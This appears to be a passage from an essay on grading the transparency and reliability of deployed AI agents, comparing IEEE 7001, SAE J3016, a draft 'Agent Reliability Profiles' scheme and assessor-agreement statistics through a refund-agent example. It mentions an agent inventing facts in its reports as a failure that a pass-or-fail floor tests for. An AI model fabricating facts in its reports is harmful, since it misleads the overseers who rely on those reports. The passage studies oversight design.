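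The need to investigate accidents is the strongest argument, because it doesn't depend on customers reading anything. Investigators can't add a recorder after a crash, so someone has to require one beforehand.

### The objections

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, list ten limits of transparency. They reject an assumption behind much of the case for it, that people who can see into a system will understand it and so be able to control it. They discuss transparency in general, but several of their points also apply to graded levels.

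A high transparency level can give false assurance. A shop could earn one by logging and explaining thousands of wrong refusals, and customers might take the level as a sign that the agent is accurate. A standard can reduce this risk by requiring every published grade to list the system, version, audience and date, but it can't stop people from reading more into the grade.

Another problem is box-ticking. If assessors check only whether a feature is present, a company can supply it in its least useful form. Ananny and Crawford describe an organisation that answers a request for its records by printing all of them, leaving someone to search hundreds of reams by hand. The digital equivalent is a log with ten million unsorted lines. A performance test would deal with this. For example, the assessor could plant faults in 20 refund cases, give an outside investigator the log for a day, and award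 the level only if the investigator finds the cause of at least 18.

The same test partly answers the complaint that openness can fail to explain anything. If a company published a neural network's billions of parameters, nobody could use them to find out why a customer was denied a refund, so the disclosure would fail the test.

Openness can also expose private information and help people cheat the system. Grading transparency separately for each audience addresses much of this problem, as with the shop's fraud signals. Ananny and Crawford themselves warn against treating complete secrecy and total openness as the only choices. Some conflict remains whatever the standard measures, because a fuller log is better evidence but also more useful to thieves.

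Measurement cannot resolve their most serious objection, which is that information may give people no power. If bad practices continue after everyone knows about them, the public may become more cynical. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) make a related point in the subtitle of *Transparent to whom*, "No algorithmic accountability without a critical audience". A customer who gets a perfect explanation but has no right of appeal still does not get a refund. Regulators, courts and consumer law have to supply that right.

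Ananny and Crawford also object that transparency leaves individuals to find, interpret and compare information. This weakens the argument about buyers more for ordinary customers than for companies, which can pay someone to read it. Ananny and Crawford propose looking across a system at the people and organisations connected to it. A grade can partly achieve this if it covers the agent as the shop uses it, including the staff who can overrule it.

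### The scale that people misread

The best-known scale for autonomous systems is J3016, first published by the engineering association SAE International in 2014. It has six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3 the system does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4 the system handles its own failures, for example by pulling onto the hard shoulder. Level 5 works the same way, but is not limited to certain conditions.

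SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines levels that describe what the driver and the system are each supposed to do. Under this taxonomy, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. The level reflects the manufacturer's design intent and is not measured, and the document imposes no requirements on the system.

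One car can also have features at several levels, such as Level 2 assistance on motorways and Level 4 automated parking. An advertisement for a "Level 4 car" might therefore refer only to its parking feature. SAE International treats the levels as names for unranked categories, so "Level 2.5" is meaningless.

People rank the SAE levels anyway. The Next Web's *SAE's vehicle automation classification system is bunk* calls this unsurprising, because the word "level" suggests a video game in which players work towards a final stage. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), an interview about the current edition, acknowledges that the scale has always been controversial but defends it as a convention that is at least comprehensive and coherent.

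IEEE 7001's levels, unlike J3016's, are meant to represent increasing amounts of one quality, transparency. But both scales run from 0 to 5, and a customer who sees "Level 4" on a refund agent could easily conclude that the agent makes fewer mistakes. A standard can make this less likely by requiring companies that quote the number to give the full phrase, such as "transparency to investigators: level 4".

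Space agencies have had a similar problem with technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA developed to describe how mature a technology is. As other fields adopted the scale, researchers complained that it was losing its meaning, and separate scales appeared for algorithms, manufacturing and much else. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes scales of maturity from scales of autonomy, which usually describe roles. It proposes rating autonomous spacecraft on two dimensions, readiness and trust, because one number couldn't represent both. The same reasoning supports grading transparency separately from accuracy and security.

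### Agent Reliability Profiles

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* is the most detailed recent proposal for statements about deployed agents. It borrows from J3016 and avoids some of that standard's problems. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues published it in September 2026 as a working draft for comment. Several of them work with MLCommons, the consortium behind the MLPerf speed tests, and Hsu used to head the US regulator of national banks.

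A Profile is a signed statement about one agent as one institution has deployed it. It claims that the agent works reliably within a stated boundary, which has four axes:

- The *autonomy tier* states how much the agent does alone, and who takes over when it can't continue.
- The *operational design domain* is the setting, including the use case, data, customers and jurisdiction. The draft lists 52 candidate use cases in finance.
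- The *action classes* are what the agent may and may not do. There are twelve, from reading data to creating further agents, ordered mainly by how hard the action is to undo.
- The *control envelope* is the set of safeguards around the agent, such as payment caps and human approval. The draft names 55.

The draft defines the scope of a deployment *D* as *S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*), where *A*⁺ contains the permitted actions and *A*⁻ the prohibited ones. The Profile adds the evidence, the floors, the validity rules and the issuer's identity.

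| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests only | Nobody needs to, because a person does the task |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person |
| T2 | Carries out a task in several steps, with human approval of every material action | The person, who follows throughout |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or when a set hazard arises | The person, after a handover |
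| T4 | Acts without approval, while software blocks anything outside its limits | The system, which moves to a tested safe state |

The refund agent would probably be at T3, because it issues refunds on its own but escalates difficult cases. Its permitted actions would include moving funds, which the draft classes as irreversible. A higher tier isn't necessarily more dangerous. Hsu and colleagues argue that a well-built T4 system may be safer than a T3 system that relies on an inattentive person.

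Evidence of what people do can change the tier, unlike in J3016. Suppose the shop's rules require staff approval for every refund, which is T2. If the log shows that staff approve every request within two seconds, the Profile records T3. Hsu and colleagues also suggest giving reviewers some wrong proposals, which are blocked from taking effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. They don't yet know what catch rate or approval time should separate the tiers.

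*Floors* are pass-or-fail conditions that good results elsewhere can't offset. In the draft's example of an agent that reviews suspicious bank transactions, one floor is that the agent invents no facts in its written reports. Failing a floor blocks the Profile. How much a passed floor proves depends on the number of tests, which the draft leaves open. If an agent invents nothing in 50 independent runs, its true rate of inventing facts could still be almost 6%.

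Both worked examples are valid for one month, or until a material change if that comes sooner. An *invalidation list* sets out which changes void the Profile and which require only some retesting. New use cases, riskier actions, the removal of a critical control and model changes that could alter tested behaviour would ordinarily void it. The draft also expects monitoring, which can void a Profile and which the institution has to rely on to notice if a provider changes its model without telling anyone. The monthly expiry limits how long a missed change can matter only if renewal involves new tests.

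Renewing a Profile does not always involve testing, because the lowest of the three levels of assurance doesn't require it. For an *Asserted* Profile (Level 1), the institution compiles its documents and settings and a named owner signs the result, but nobody runs the agent. For a *Validated* Profile (Level 2), the institution tests the agent in its own environment. For a *Verified* Profile (Level 3), an independent assessor runs the same tests.

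Each axis gets its own assurance level, and the headline level is the lowest of the four. If an outside assessor has verified the autonomy tier and permitted actions but the shop has only asserted its safeguards, the headline level is 1. A separate flag marks agents that an independent assessor has also run in a shared environment with hidden tests. Only those results support comparisons between institutions, so a buyer can't use two ordinary Profiles to decide which agent is better.

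Many companies now build agents on a shared internal platform. The draft gives the platform its own Profile, which caps what any agent on it may do. This saves work, but if the platform's claim proves false, the Profile of every agent that relies on it becomes void.

These levels grade the evidence for a claim and how independent that evidence is, not transparency in the sense of IEEE 7001. The draft excludes explainability, fairness and the adequacy of cybersecurity from its scope, so a Verified Profile could describe an agent that never gives customers reasons for its decisions.

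Hsu and colleagues also report no field results for the Profile, and they haven't settled who would qualify as an independent assessor. They accept that institutions will want favourable classifications. Their first test of success is whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words. They plan to drop the later stages if Profiles prove expensive to produce or don't help with decisions.

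### A complete grade for the refund agent

Most of the Profile's structure would also suit a transparency grade. Level 3 for users requires a brief, immediate explanation of what the agent has just done. The table shows what the shop might have to publish to claim that level. The figures are invented.

| Parameter | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | The refund agent as of 1 October, with its model version, instructions, tools and policy pages |
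| Audience | Customers whose refund the agent refused, including those who use screen readers |
| Evidence | 200 refusals that the assessors drew at random from the September log, with the explanation each customer received |
| Test and threshold | At least 190 explanations match the rule and facts in the log |
| Floor | No explanation reveals another customer's data |
| Assessors | Two outsiders working separately, with their rate of agreement |
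| Validity | One month, or until the model, instructions, tools or returns policy change |

The assessors have to draw the sample themselves, because the shop could otherwise pick its 200 best explanations. The threshold of 190 allows for chance. If 190 of the 200 explanations are right, the assessors can be 95% confident that the true rate is above 90%, but 185 would not be enough.

The evidence required should depend on the transparency level. A document is enough to prove that a manual exists, but showing that a system's explanations are true requires a test. Winfield and colleagues expected later, field-specific versions of IEEE 7001 to make its general definitions more precise, and a version for customer service could set numbers like these.

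The choice of assessor depends partly on cost. The shop could reasonably check its own manual, but customers would find it harder to detect a false claim about its explanations, so the case for using an outsider there is stronger. Either way, the standard should require the company to disclose who did the assessment and who paid for it.

The validity window can differ between audiences. A grade for investigators might last a year, because a log format changes only when someone rewrites the logging software. Explanations that a language model writes can change with any update. NASA certifies a flight design once, however many units it builds, as long as the design stays the same. Chance and colleagues point out that conventional methods assume engineers can fully state a system's requirements before it goes into operation, which is a poor fit for systems that change in use.

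### When two assessors disagree

A buyer can rely on a grade only if another competent assessor would have awarded it. Suppose two assessors separately check the same 100 criteria:

| | Second assessor: pass | Second assessor: fail |
|---|---|---|
| First assessor: pass | 60 | 10 |
| First assessor: fail | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 of the 100. But each of them passes 70 criteria, so they would often agree even if they marked at random at that rate. Both would pass a criterion 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both would fail it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), which makes 58% agreement by chance. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the assessors achieved:

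κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52,

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. A common rule of thumb calls 0.52 "moderate". With only 100 criteria, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.71.

The disagreement matters more in practice than "80% agreement" suggests. Of the 40 criteria that at least one assessor failed, both failed only 20, so they disagreed about half of the possible faults. If a level requires a product to pass five such criteria, and the disagreements are independent, a product that gets the level from the first assessor has only a 46% chance, or (60/70)⁵, of getting it from the second. A supplier that fails could try another assessor, so the standard should require suppliers to disclose failed attempts.

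The same correction applies to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose scorers agreed on 89% of the answers in 2025. If each scorer initially gave a point for about 31% of the indicators, roughly the average score before companies replied, kappa was about 0.74. That is considerably higher than the invented assessors' kappa, and it shows that people can apply yes-or-no questions about disclosure fairly consistently, though judging whether an explanation is adequate is probably harder.

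Kappa can mislead when almost everything passes. Suppose two assessors both pass 90 of 100 criteria and disagree about the other ten, with each assessor passing five that the other fails. They agree 90% of the time, but kappa is slightly below zero. A standard should therefore require the full table of agreements and disagreements as well as kappa.

IEEE 7001 produces only five grades per product, far too few to estimate how often assessors agree. The standard's owners would need two assessors to grade each of perhaps several dozen products. If assessors often differ on a criterion, the most likely remedy is to rewrite it. Assessors could instead discuss each case until they agree, which would give the product a grade but wouldn't show what a third assessor would have decided.

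### Why levels should not be averaged

The levels are ranks, so level 4 for investigators provides more than level 2 but not necessarily twice as much, and the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. The designers Schor and colleagues surveyed found level 2 for users harder to provide than level 3.

Averaging transparency levels requires equal steps between them. Suppose product A has level 3 for both users and investigators, while product B has level 1 for users and level 5 for investigators. The table gives their averages under three ways of assigning points to levels 1 to 5, all of which keep the levels in the same order.

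| Points for levels 1 to 5 | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 6, 10 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 1, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 8 | 5.5 |

Products A and B can tie, or either can win, depending on how points are assigned, and the standard gives no reason to choose one assignment over another. Weighted versions of kappa, which count a disagreement between assessors as smaller when their ratings are closer, involve a similar choice about the distance between levels.

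Averaging also lets a good result for one audience hide a failure for another. An excellent manual doesn't help an investigator if the robot kept no log. The lowest level works for the Profile's headline because it avoids both problems. It depends only on the order of the levels, so A's lowest is 3 and B's is 1 whatever points the levels are given.

Reporting only the minimum would be too crude for transparency. In the earlier example, the refund agent scored 0 for lawyers because the shop had no quality certificate. Its headline score would stay at 0 even if the shop gave every customer a true explanation, so the shop would have little reason to do so. It is better to publish all five levels and set a floor for each audience the risk assessment shows to be at risk. A regulator that wants a figure for a whole market can count how many products reach each level for a given audience, since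 a count doesn't depend on the distance between levels.
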